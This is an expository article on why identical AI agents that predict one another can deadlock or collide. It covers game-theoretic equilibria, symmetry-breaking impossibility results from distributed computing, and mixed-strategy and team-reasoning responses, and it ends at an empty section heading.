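# Deadlock among identical AI agents that predict one another

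## Games, equilibria and what it means for agents to be identical

Deadlock among identical agents is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It arises when several agents run the same decision procedure and each tries to choose its action by predicting the others, which are also predicting it. This is called mutual modelling. The reasoning can be circular or fail to end. It can also end quickly with every agent choosing the same action when the task requires different ones. In the broad sense, deadlock is any such reasoning or action that reaches no acceptable resolution.

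No two people reason exactly alike, so for a long time the problem was mostly a thought experiment. It has become practical because developers now run many instances of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as teams of agents. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes such teams as typically several instances of one model. If two instances have to divide two jobs and can't communicate, the same reasoning may lead both to choose the same job.

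### Three small games

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. In a simultaneous game, no player sees another's choice before making its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains that players who cannot observe one another have to choose as if they were choosing at the same moment. Two agents that act an hour apart without communicating are therefore playing a simultaneous game.

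A payoff table shows all this. One agent picks the row and the other picks the column. Each cell lists the row agent's payoff first, then the column agent's.

In a coordination game the agents gain by choosing the same action. The smallest version pays each of them 1 if they match and 0 otherwise:

| Coordination | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A couple who have lost each other in a department store are in the same position but have more options. They can meet on any floor, as long as both go there.

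In an anti-coordination game the agents gain by choosing different actions:

| Anti-coordination | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If both taxis drive to the same place, one group gets no ride.

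In both of these games the agents want exactly the same thing. Chicken adds a conflict. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If one driver goes straight, the other still needs to give way, because a crash is the worst result for both. But each would prefer to be the one who goes straight.

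### Best responses and equilibria

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In Chicken, the best response to a driver who swerves is to go straight, which yields 4 instead of 3, and the best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, which yields 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, even though it gives them 3 each, because either could get 4 by going straight while the other still swerves.

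*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a mixed strategy as a set of probabilities, one for each of a player's actions, that add up to 1. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. The payoffs from mixed strategies are averages weighted by these probabilities. Nash also shows that a set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the other players' strategies. So a player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, because otherwise the player would do better to drop the one with the lower payoff.

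In the anti-coordination game, suppose the other agent plays A with probability q. Playing A then has an expected payoff of 1 − q, because it succeeds only when the other agent plays B, and playing B has an expected payoff of q. The best response is A when q is below 1/2 and B when q is above 1/2, and the two are equally good when q is exactly 1/2. If one agent plays A for certain, the other's best response is B, and A is in turn the best response to B. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, (A, B) and (B, A), in which each agent receives 1. In any other equilibrium, both agents mix. Each must then be indifferent between A and B, which requires the other to play A with probability 1/2. The only mixed equilibrium is therefore the one in which both agents play A with probability 1/2. They choose different actions half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 1/2.

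Tossing fair coins is an equilibrium because neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. Emmons and colleagues note that when one taxi tosses a coin, nothing the other does changes the expected result. The fair coin is also the best strategy that both taxis could share. The coordination game has a fair-coin equilibrium too, alongside (A, A) and (B, B), but there the coin is the worst strategy the agents could share. Its expected payoff is 1/2, while either pure strategy, used by both, would give 1.

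For Chicken, let p be the probability that the other driver goes straight. Swerving has an expected payoff of 3(1 − p) + 1·p = 3 − 2p, and going straight has an expected payoff of 4(1 − p) + 0·p = 4 − 4p. These are equal when p = 1/2. Going straight is better when p is lower, and swerving is better when p is higher. The equilibria are (Straight, Swerve), (Swerve, Straight), and a mixed one in which each driver goes straight half the time. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver's expected payoff is 2, less than the 3 each would get if both swerved, and a quarter of encounters end in a crash.

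The crash rate depends on the payoffs. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −10 in a crash, 1 for going straight while the other swerves, and −1 for swerving while the other goes straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in ten, so they crash once in a hundred encounters.

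### Symmetric games and Nash's theorem

All three games are symmetric, meaning that their rules treat every player identically (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004, *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games*). In a two-player payoff table, agents that swap actions also swap payoffs. A symmetric equilibrium is one in which every agent uses the same strategy. The pair of fair coins is symmetric, as is (A, A) in the coordination game, but (Straight, Swerve) is not.

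Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has an equilibrium, and that every such game that is symmetric has a symmetric equilibrium. In the proof, every player adjusts its strategy by shifting some probability towards any action with a higher payoff than its current mixture. Small changes in the strategies change the adjustment only slightly, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged. Nash shows that no player can gain by changing strategy alone from such a combination, which makes it an equilibrium. The adjustment also treats interchangeable players alike, so players who start with the same strategy still share a strategy afterwards. Brouwer's theorem therefore also applies to just the combinations in which all players use the same strategy, and one that the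 adjustment leaves unchanged is a symmetric equilibrium.

The theorem does not guarantee a symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies, and Chicken has none, as Fey points out in *Symmetric Games With Only Asymmetric Equilibria* (2011). If both drivers swerve, either gains by going straight; if both go straight, either gains by swerving. Anti-coordination games lack one for the same reason. Cheng and colleagues show that a symmetric game with two actions always has some pure equilibrium. For two players with actions A and B, if neither (A, A) nor (B, B) is an equilibrium, then B is the better reply to A and A is the better reply to B, so (A, B) is an equilibrium. But the agents act differently in that equilibrium, so agents confined to a shared strategy can reach an equilibrium only by randomizing.

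The restriction to finite games is needed as well. In one of Fey's examples, two players each name a number from 0 to 1 and both receive the larger of the two, except that both receive nothing if both name 1. It is an equilibrium for one player to name 1 and the other to name less, but there is no symmetric equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. If both players use a strategy that gives 1 a positive probability, they sometimes both name 1 and receive nothing, so a number just under 1 would do better than 1. If they use a strategy that gives 1 zero probability, the best reply is to name 1. An agent that must answer in a limited number of characters has finitely many possible answers, so exceptions of this kind are unlikely to matter in the cases of interest here.

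Nash's own notion of symmetry covers any relabelling of players and actions that leaves the payoffs unchanged, not just an exchange of players. This makes the coordination game harder than it looks, because A and B are interchangeable too. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate the point with a game in which two players must name the same colour. Matching on yellow, blue or green gives each player 12, matching on red gives each 10, and a mismatch gives nothing. If nothing but the payoffs distinguishes the colours, the players have no reason to favour one of the three better ones and should give each of them the same probability. Mixing evenly over those three gives only 4 on average, so the sensible choice is red. The game with only A and B has no option like red, so an agent that treats the two actions alike can only choose between them at random, with equal probability.

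### What the agents must know about each other

An equilibrium is a property of a whole set of strategies, and a lone agent cannot use that property alone to choose which set to aim for. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game of Chicken in which each driver looks for a pure equilibrium and correctly finds one, but they crash because each has found a different equilibrium, the one that favours itself.

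It would help if each agent knew what the other expected, so common knowledge matters here. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but may think nobody else knows. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, and the economist Robert Aumann independently gave another definition in 1976.

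The usual analysis of a game assumes that the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, where a rational player chooses the action with the highest average payoff given what it knows. These assumptions may not determine what the players choose. Suppose that one of the couple in the department store considers going to the second floor. This makes sense only if his partner is likely to go there too. She will go only if she expects him to, which depends on what she thinks he expects her to do, and so on. The payoffs are the same on every floor, so common knowledge of them doesn't settle the choice, though common knowledge that both will go to the second floor would.

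### Three grades of sameness

People use "identical" of agents in at least three senses, and arguments about deadlock often turn on which of them holds.

The weakest sense in which agents can be identical is that they have the same payoffs. Two strangers playing Chicken are identical in this sense because the game is symmetric, but this implies nothing about how either of them thinks. If one is bold and the other timid, the timid one will probably swerve and let the other pass.

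A stronger condition is that the agents run the same decision procedure, which makes them copies. A decision procedure takes in information, and perhaps some random bits (the computer's equivalent of coin tosses), and returns an action. Copies may receive different inputs. Emmons and colleagues remark that agents with a shared strategy need not behave identically, because the strategy can depend on each agent's situation. In Hayler, Chirra and colleagues' *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two instances of one model, which are copies with different information, play a cooperative game in different roles.

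The strongest condition for agents to be identical is that they run the same procedure with the same information and the same random bits. Such agents must act alike, because the procedure returns one result for a given set of inputs. They therefore cannot complete tasks that require them to act differently from one another.

Copies may also have the same information but separate random bits. They then have the same probabilities of acting in each way but may act differently on a given occasion, as the symmetric mixed equilibria describe. If they share their random bits instead, their payoffs change. In the anti-coordination game, two copies that toss the same coin always collide and get 0, whereas separate coins would give them an average of 1/2. In Chicken, they both swerve half the time and crash the other half, for an average of 1.5 each instead of 2. In the coordination game, sharing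 the coin helps, since they always match and get 1.

Two instances of one language model usually meet the middle condition because they are copies with separate random bits and often different information. The model turns the text so far into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one at random, separately for each instance. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely option. In principle, two instances at temperature 0 with the same prompt meet the strongest condition, and Yuan and colleagues found that they can come very close to it in practice. In their experiment, pairs of agents had to clear eight targets within ten steps. Pairs with identical descriptions at temperature 0 finished in 0.7% of episodes when each target required exactly one agent, and in 100% when each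 target required both agents at once.

Setting the temperature to 0 still doesn't guarantee identical outputs. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The answers differed because the server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. After he rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. So the strongest condition can be met, but only through deliberate engineering. Two instances on an ordinary commercial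 service may get a little accidental randomness.

How often agents meet even the middle condition depends on who set them up. A developer who starts five instances of a model for one project is running copies. Agents that belong to different people are less likely to be copies. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, consider it rare for an agent to meet an exact copy of itself, since the two would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. But near-copies are common, because most users pick from a handful of the most capable models, and models from different companies have turned out to resemble one another in their errors and in some of their strategic choices.

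Agents can also be copies without knowing it, and how they model each other depends on what they know. Hayler and colleagues include an instruction telling the model that its partner is an identical instance of itself in a different role. If both instances receive this instruction, the fact becomes mutual knowledge. It becomes common knowledge only if each also believes that the other has been told, which the model has to infer because it isn't in the instruction.

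## The argument that identical agents cannot take different parts

"Deadlock" in the broad sense covers four failures, which have different causes and different remedies.

- Predictions can cycle. In the anti-coordination game, where two agents gain only by choosing different actions, an agent may expect its copy to choose A and so prefer B. But the copy will then prefer B too, which makes A the better choice, and so on.
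- Computation can go on forever. If each agent decides by simulating the other in full, the simulation has to include the other's simulation of the first agent, and so on without end, so neither reaches a decision.
- The agents can find several equilibria and no reason to pick one. The couple in the department store know that any floor would do, which is exactly their problem.
- The agents can keep colliding, or keep waiting for each other, because they act in step. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to one side, then both to the other.

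Computer scientists use "deadlock" more narrowly, for a situation in which every process (running program) in a group is waiting for another to act, so none can proceed. In a livelock, the processes keep acting but make no progress, like the people in the corridor. Both terms describe agents that act in step, but they don't fit the other failures well. An agent stuck in an endless simulation isn't waiting for anyone, and an agent that faces several equilibria can act at any time but has no reason to choose one over another.

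### The dining philosophers

The standard example of deadlock in computing is the dining philosophers problem. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set it as an exam exercise in 1965, originally with computers that competed for tape drives. In the version in his *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and they alternate between thinking and eating. Eating takes two forks, so neighbours can't eat at the same time. Suppose every philosopher follows the same rule: pick up the left fork once it is free, then do the same with the right fork, eat, and put both down. If all five get hungry at once, each picks up the left fork and waits forever for the right one, which a neighbour is holding. Dijkstra called this a "deadly embrace".

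It may not help for a philosopher who finds the right fork taken to put the left one down and try again a minute later. If the five keep in step, they will all pick up their left forks and put them down again forever, so the deadlock becomes a livelock.

Dijkstra's solution uses a shared record of who is thinking, hungry or eating, which only one philosopher at a time can read or change. A hungry philosopher starts to eat only when neither neighbour is eating. This prevents deadlock, but two neighbours can still starve the philosopher between them by taking turns eating. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, call a system deadlock-free if, whenever someone is hungry, someone eventually eats, and lockout-free if every hungry philosopher eventually eats.

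Lehmann and Rabin also consider philosophers who have no common record like Dijkstra's and share only the forks between neighbours. They prove that if these philosophers are identical and deterministic (they make no random choices) and start in the same state, no set of rules can guarantee that even one of them eats. The proof is one case of a more general argument about identical agents.

### The premises and the proof

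The general argument has five premises:

1. The agents run the same procedure.
2. They have the same information, and none has a name, number or position that would tell it apart from the others.
3. They have no independent randomness. Either the procedure uses no random bits or all the agents receive the same ones.
4. They move simultaneously, so no agent sees what another does in a round before it acts in that round itself.
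5. The task requires them to take different actions.

The agents therefore fail, whatever their procedure is. If they act immediately, they must act alike, because they are identical in the strongest sense. The proof also shows that exchanging messages first cannot lead one of them to give way.

Let an agent's state be everything it holds in memory. In each round, both agents send a message, receive the other's message and compute a new state. The agents start in the same state. Suppose they are in the same state at the beginning of some round. The message an agent sends depends only on its state and the random bits, so both send, and therefore receive, the same message. An agent's new state depends only on its old state, the message it received and the random bits, so both end the round in the same state. By induction, they are in the same state after every round. An agent's action also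 depends on its state, so if one agent takes job A after the tenth round, so does the other.

The textbook chapter *Leader Election* gives this proof for a ring of any number of computers. Each computer's neighbours are in the same state as every other computer's neighbours, so all the computers receive the same messages.

Suppose an agent proposes to take A and leave B to its copy. It receives the same proposal at the same moment. If it accommodates the copy by switching to B, the copy switches to B too. Giving A to the sender of the longer message doesn't help either, because the messages are equally long. In the discussion under *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, an online essay about games against a copy of oneself, the essay's author points out that exchanging messages is useless from the start, because the agent can work out what it would receive by asking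 itself what it would send.

The proof places no limit on how intelligent the procedure is, how long it runs or how many messages it sends.

### What Angluin proved

The computer scientist Dana Angluin published the classic result of this kind in 1980. In *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks* (1996), Kranakis describes her paper as the first serious study of anonymous networks, whose processors have no identities. Angluin asked how much each processor needs to know about itself, the others and the layout of the network for the network to do useful work. The main task she studied was leader election, which is a natural test of symmetry breaking because exactly one processor must take the part of leader.

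In her setting, whether anonymous processors can break symmetry without randomness depends on the shape of the network. Later authors often summarise her result too broadly. For example, *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) states that she proved it impossible.

In Angluin's model, all processors run the same program, can tell their own links apart, and interact in pairs. *Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem* (2007) likens an interaction to a joint coin toss that one neighbour always wins and the other always loses. Two linked processors can therefore elect a leader in one interaction. Kranakis reports that Angluin also found election possible in a complete network, where every processor is linked to every other. That makes sense, since any two remaining candidates can meet and each meeting can eliminate one of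 them.

In a ring of four processors, however, opposite processors can stay alike for as long as the program runs, even though each interaction separates neighbours. We can number the processors 1 to 4 around the ring, though the program can't use these numbers. If 1 interacts with 2 and wins, while 3 interacts with 4 and wins, then 1 and 3 are in the same state, and so are 2 and 4. Next, 2 interacts with 3 while 4 interacts with 1, and the results can match again. Itai and Rodeh conclude in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* that either the ring gets two leaders or the algorithm never terminates.

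Angluin's general theorem applies to every network that looks, from the inside, like a smaller one. A network G is a covering of a smaller network H if each processor in G has a counterpart in H, and its neighbours correspond one to one to the neighbours of that counterpart. A ring of six is a covering of a ring of three, because it wraps around the smaller ring twice. Casteigts, Métivier and Robson explain the key step, which they call Angluin's lifting lemma, in *Revisiting the Role of Coverings in Anonymous Networks* (2021). For any run of a program on H, there is a possible run on G in which all the processors with the same counterpart behave identically. If the run on H produces one leader, the run on G produces several, so no deterministic program can elect a leader in G.

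Boldi, Shammah and colleagues note in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* that Angluin's model is unorthodox but that her proof works in all reasonable models of parallel computation. The result for just two processors, however, does depend on the model. They write that two linked processors can elect a leader if only one is active at a time, but not if both compute in step. The induction proof above applies to two copies that exchange messages simultaneously.

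### Dropping one premise at a time

The problem is easy to solve if the agents may run different procedures, because one can always take A and the other can always take B. Similarly, the dining philosophers avoid deadlock if one of them reaches for the right fork first while the others reach for the left. That philosopher and the neighbour on the right then reach for the same fork first, so one of them has to wait empty-handed and the full circle of waiting can't form. But somebody has to choose the odd philosopher before the meal.

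Agents with different information can act differently while running the same procedure. If one copy has the number 1 and the other has the number 2, both can follow the rule that number 1 takes A and number 2 takes B. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the usual version for computers, in which the processor with the smallest (or largest) identity wins. Position can also distinguish agents. When three agents stand in a line, the middle one can recognise itself because only it has two neighbours.

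The shape of a network sometimes makes election possible even though no single processor stands out at first sight. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) reports that when there are two groups of processors, and every member of each group is linked to every member of the other, election is possible exactly when the group sizes have no common factor greater than 1. Two groups of two form the ring of four again, so election is impossible. Election is possible with groups of two and three. The sets of lookalike processors in a covering all have the same size, which here must divide both 2 and 3, so each set has only one member.

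Identical agents can separate by chance if each tosses its own coin. However, *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* shows that no procedure can guarantee success by a fixed deadline. Such a procedure would have to work even when all the agents' coins fell the same way. With the coins fixed like that, it would be a deterministic procedure that breaks the symmetry, and the induction proof shows that no such procedure exists.

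Taking turns helps if the second agent can see what the first one did. Both copies can then follow the rule "take A, unless the other has already taken it, in which case take B". But something still has to determine who goes first. Patil and colleagues argue that for identical agents with nobody in charge, agreeing on an order is the same problem as agreeing on who takes which part.

Taking turns doesn't always let identical agents take different parts, though, because differences in timing help only if they affect what the agents observe. In Lehmann and Rabin's proof, a scheduler goes around the table and has each philosopher in turn perform one small action. Within a round, they all do the same thing to the fork on the same side. Each therefore handles a different fork, and no one sees a change that another philosopher has made in that round. When the round ends, the table is symmetric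 again and nobody has eaten. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* similarly proves that no election algorithm is certain to finish on rings where messages can take any length of time to arrive.

An order of moves can also distinguish otherwise identical agents. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* discusses a game that is symmetric when written as a payoff table. Once it is common knowledge that player 1 moves first, the players are no longer interchangeable, and one of the equilibria becomes the more likely outcome.

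### When acting alike is what the task requires

Without the last premise, the same proof shows that copies succeed in the coordination game. Copies that remain in the same state choose the same action, so they always match. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' identical pairs always finished when each target required both agents.

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* compares a game that two players win if their pennies match with one that they win if the pennies differ. Swapping the words "heads" and "tails" for just one player turns the first game into the second. Game theorists normally treat such a renaming as irrelevant, yet exact copies with no independent source of randomness always win the matching game and always lose the other.

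Copies read the same symbols and produce the same symbol, and a payoff table doesn't record which of one player's symbols corresponds to which of the other's. Suppose the two taxis are copies, but one taxi's map has the names of the two destinations swapped. Both taxis choose "A" and drive to different places. The swapped map is a difference in information, even though neither taxi knows about it. Similarly, the philosophers who all pick up "the left fork" pick up five different forks. So when the argument refers to "different actions", it has to mean different outputs from the procedure.

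The argument's premises don't involve prediction. Two copies that ignore each other and always choose A collide just as surely as two that study each other closely. Mutual modelling therefore doesn't cause these collisions, and better modelling won't prevent them, because a copy can be certain that the other will make the same choice and still have no way to choose differently.

Prediction creates a separate difficulty. In the anti-coordination game, an agent's best response to a correct prediction of its copy's action is the opposite action. But a deterministic copy in the same state always chooses the same action as the agent. The prediction and the response can't both be right, so an agent that keeps revising one to fit the other cycles endlessly. Endless computation can occur even when the agents don't need to differ. In the coordination game, two copies that must simulate each other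 before choosing will never choose, although any fixed choice built into their procedure would have succeeded.

### Harsanyi and Selten's requirement

Game theorists reached a related conclusion by asking what a theory of rational play should recommend. In *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games*, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1982) sought a theory that selects exactly one equilibrium in every game, and they required it to treat isomorphic games alike. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the players and their actions turns one into the other, apart from differences in the scales of the payoffs. If the theory selects an equilibrium in one game, it must select the correspondingly renamed equilibrium in the other.

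This limits what the theory can select in symmetric games, because exchanging the players leaves a symmetric game unchanged. Suppose the theory selects (A, B) in the anti-coordination game, so that player 1 takes A and player 2 takes B. If the players' names are exchanged, the selected equilibrium becomes (B, A). But the payoff table is the same as before, so the theory must still select (A, B). Since it selects only one equilibrium per game, it can select neither. That leaves the equilibrium in which both players flip fair coins, which is the same after the exchange. Each agent then expects a payoff of 1/2, although either of the excluded equilibria would have given both agents 1.

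In Chicken, the requirement excludes both equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. This leaves only the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver's average payoff is 2. In the excluded equilibria, the two drivers' payoffs average 2.5 and there are no crashes.

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, tell a story that makes it easier to accept a theory of rationality that rules out the better equilibria. Each player hires a different game theorist as a consultant. Both consultants write down the payoff table, and each will probably call the client "player 1". In Chicken, if the theory they have both learned selects (Straight, Swerve), both consultants advise going straight, and their clients crash. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics therefore require advice to be a Nash equilibrium, to give interchangeable actions equal probability, and to be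 the same for interchangeable players. Yildiz (2015) develops a similar idea for games in which players may have different information. He constructs a way of selecting actions in which players with identical information always act alike, however the modeller has represented that information.

Harsanyi and Selten's requirement is looser than the argument about copies because it allows independent coins, but stricter because it also applies to interchangeable actions, which copies can tell apart by their names. In the coordination game, two copies can both choose A because it comes first in the alphabet, but under a theory that ignores names, they have to toss coins. In another of Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's examples, four players sit around a table with four identical objects on it, and each player receives $12 if they all choose the same object. If each player independently picks an object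 at random, with equal probability, they succeed one time in 64. Four deterministic copies with the same numbered list of the objects would succeed every time. If they had no list and each chose the object at its own near left, they could end up with four different objects.

### Real agents are never perfectly symmetric

Both arguments rely on exact symmetry, which real agents don't have. Two taxis start on different streets, and two computers have slightly different clocks. Boldi and colleagues observe that if processors run at random speeds in continuous time, the probability that two events coincide exactly is zero. In *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity*, Blanchard and Guerraoui study how little asymmetry anonymous processors need to give themselves distinct names. Processors usually rely on an asymmetric network or independent random bits, but Blanchard and Guerraoui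 show that much less asymmetry is enough under some assumptions about time.

So the objection is serious, and the impossibility proof doesn't apply to agents with even a slight difference they can use. But many differences are useless. Boldi and colleagues draw a network in which one processor's place is unique, meaning that no rearrangement that preserves the links can move it elsewhere. Yet no algorithm can elect a leader there, because the processor can't discover from its own interactions that its place is unique. Accidental differences may also be too rare to rely on. Of the 1,000 answers that Horace He collected to one request, two picked at random would differ at the point where the answers first diverge only about 1.6% of the time.

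A difference that every agent can see helps only if they all use it in the same way. Suppose one taxi starts north of the other and both know it. They could agree that the northern taxi takes the passengers who are going home, or that the southern one does, and either rule would work. But if the northern taxi follows the first rule and the southern taxi follows the second, both drive to those passengers. Copies have an advantage because the same procedure gives them the same rule, provided they describe their positions in the same terms. Agents with different procedures have to settle on a rule, which is another coordination problem. Fairness further complicates the choice of rule. Chandy and Misra, who also work on the dining philosophers, argue that a process that wins a conflict must have some property that distinguishes it from the others, but that the property shouldn't always favour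 the same process.

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics show that whether a difference between objects helps players coordinate can depend on whether they share a way of using it. In the version of their game with two players and four objects, if one object carries a different symbol from the rest, both players can pick it and so choose the same object every time, even if they have never seen either symbol before. If two objects carry one symbol and two carry another, players who rank the same symbol first, and know that they do, can narrow the choice to two objects and match half the time. If they have no common ranking, the symbols don't help, and they match a quarter of the time, as they would if the objects were identical.

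## Predicting an opponent who is predicting you

In 1935 the economist Oskar Morgenstern used a detective story to attack the assumption that people foresee the future perfectly. Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) reprints the passage. Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover. His enemy, Professor Moriarty, saw him leave and can follow in a faster special train. Holmes expects this and gets off at a station on the way. A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen that and stopped there too, in which case Holmes should have stayed on to Dover, and so on. Morgenstern thought that more knowledge could not end this chain. Only an arbitrary decision could, and an opponent with perfect foresight would foresee that too. He complained that the assumption turns people into "exactly equal demi-gods", which is close to the position of two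 identical AI agents.

### The chase as a game

Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later treated the chase as a game, with Canterbury as the only stop before Dover. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces their payoffs. Moriarty gets 100 if he catches Holmes, who then dies. He gets −50 if Holmes reaches Dover alone and escapes abroad, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while he goes on to Dover. The game is zero-sum, so Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed. Moriarty picks the row and Holmes the column:

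| Moriarty / Holmes | Dover | Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Dover** | 100, −100 | 0, 0 |
| **Canterbury** | −50, 50 | 100, −100 |

If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty's best response is to go there too. Holmes should then switch to Canterbury, Moriarty should follow, and Holmes should switch back to Dover. Whichever pair of choices they make, one of them would gain by changing his, so the game has no pure equilibrium. An agent reasoning about the anti-coordination game can go through a similar cycle, but that game has two pure equilibria where the cycle would stop.

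Von Neumann's solution was to assign probabilities to the options. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* goes through the calculation. Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability p. If Moriarty goes to Dover, Holmes's expected payoff is −100p. If Moriarty stops at Canterbury, it is 50p − 100(1 − p) = 150p − 100. The first payoff falls as p rises and the second grows, so Holmes's worst-case payoff is highest when the two are equal, at p = 0.4. The same calculation for Moriarty gives a probability of 0.6 for Dover. Holmes then dies 48% of the time, escapes abroad 16% of the time, and gets away at Canterbury the other 36%.

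This at least partly answers Morgenstern's paradox. Each man can correctly foresee the other's probabilities even though he can't foresee which station the other will choose. Uneasy Money adds the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1937 reply that correct foresight is part of what "equilibrium" means, and that economists need not claim that foresight produces an equilibrium. If a game has no equilibrium, the players can't all have correct foresight.

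### Why mix in those proportions?

When Moriarty goes to Dover 60% of the time, Holmes's average payoff is −40 at either station. If Holmes is indifferent between the stations, why should he choose at random with 40/60 odds?

In a zero-sum game, the coin protects Holmes because an opponent who can reproduce all of his reasoning still can't reproduce a private coin toss. The 40/60 mix guarantees Holmes an average of −40 whatever Moriarty does, and no other mix guarantees as much. If both men toss fair coins instead, Holmes averages −37.5, which is slightly better. But if Moriarty works out that Holmes is tossing a fair coin, he will go to Dover every time, and Holmes's average falls to −50.

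The fair coin in the anti-coordination game offers similar protection, since it guarantees an average of 1/2 whatever the other agent does. The equilibrium mix in Chicken does not, because it averages only 0.5 against a driver who always goes straight, while swerving guarantees 1. A cautious driver would therefore swerve, but it is not an equilibrium for both drivers to swerve.

Harsanyi offered a different justification for mixed strategies in 1973. If each player's payoffs vary a little in ways that only that player knows, each player almost always has one best action and doesn't need to randomize. The others can't see the variations, so the choice looks random to them, in roughly the equilibrium proportions. This works for strangers but not for copies with the same information, because whatever leads one copy to choose A leads the other to choose A as well.

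### Reasoning to a fixed depth

Real players stop predicting each other's predictions at some point. In the 1990s, economists including Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel developed a model, now known as level-k reasoning, in which players follow the chain of predictions for only a few steps. A level-0 player acts without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on.

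In the anti-coordination game, suppose a level-0 agent picks A. A level-1 agent then picks B, a level-2 agent picks A, and so on. Two agents at the same level always collide, as do agents two levels apart, while agents one level apart always succeed. If the level-0 agent picks at random instead, a level-1 agent is indifferent between A and B and needs a tie-breaking rule. Two copies have the same rule, so they still collide at every level from 1 upwards.

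A level-k agent assumes that the other agent thinks one step less than it does. This is always false when the other agent is a copy, though it may be a reasonable guess about a stranger. If the agent tried to correct the mistake by thinking one step further, its copy would do the same, and the assumption would still be false.

### Hi-Lo

Best-response reasoning can also fall short when the agents want to act alike and one way of doing so is plainly better. The standard example is the Hi-Lo game:

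| Hi-Lo | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Low, Low) is a Nash equilibrium, even though it seems obvious that both players should choose High. If one player expects the other to choose High with probability q, High is worth 2q and Low is worth 1 − q, so High is better only if q is above 1/3. The right value of q depends on what the other player expects, as it did for the couple in the department store. A player who is sure that the other will choose Low is right to choose Low, and the definition of a best response doesn't rule out that belief.

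The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach concluded that each player should ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will do?" This is called team reasoning. A team reasoner ranks the combinations of actions, finds that (High, High) is best for the team, and does its part by choosing High. Bacharach added that people reason this way only when they see the problem as one for "us", which depends partly on how the situation is presented.

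Other arguments also lead to High. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book gave priority to an equilibrium that is better for everyone. But an individual best-responder has a reason to follow that principle only if it expects the other player to follow it too, which was the original problem. Level-k reasoning also gives High if level 0 picks at random, since High then averages 1 and Low averages 1/2. This is an odd justification for a sensible choice, because it ultimately depends on a belief that somebody is choosing at random.

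Team reasoning helps less in the anti-coordination game, because two combinations, (A, B) and (B, A), are tied for best. Each agent knows that one of them should take A, but not which one.

### What common knowledge of rationality implies

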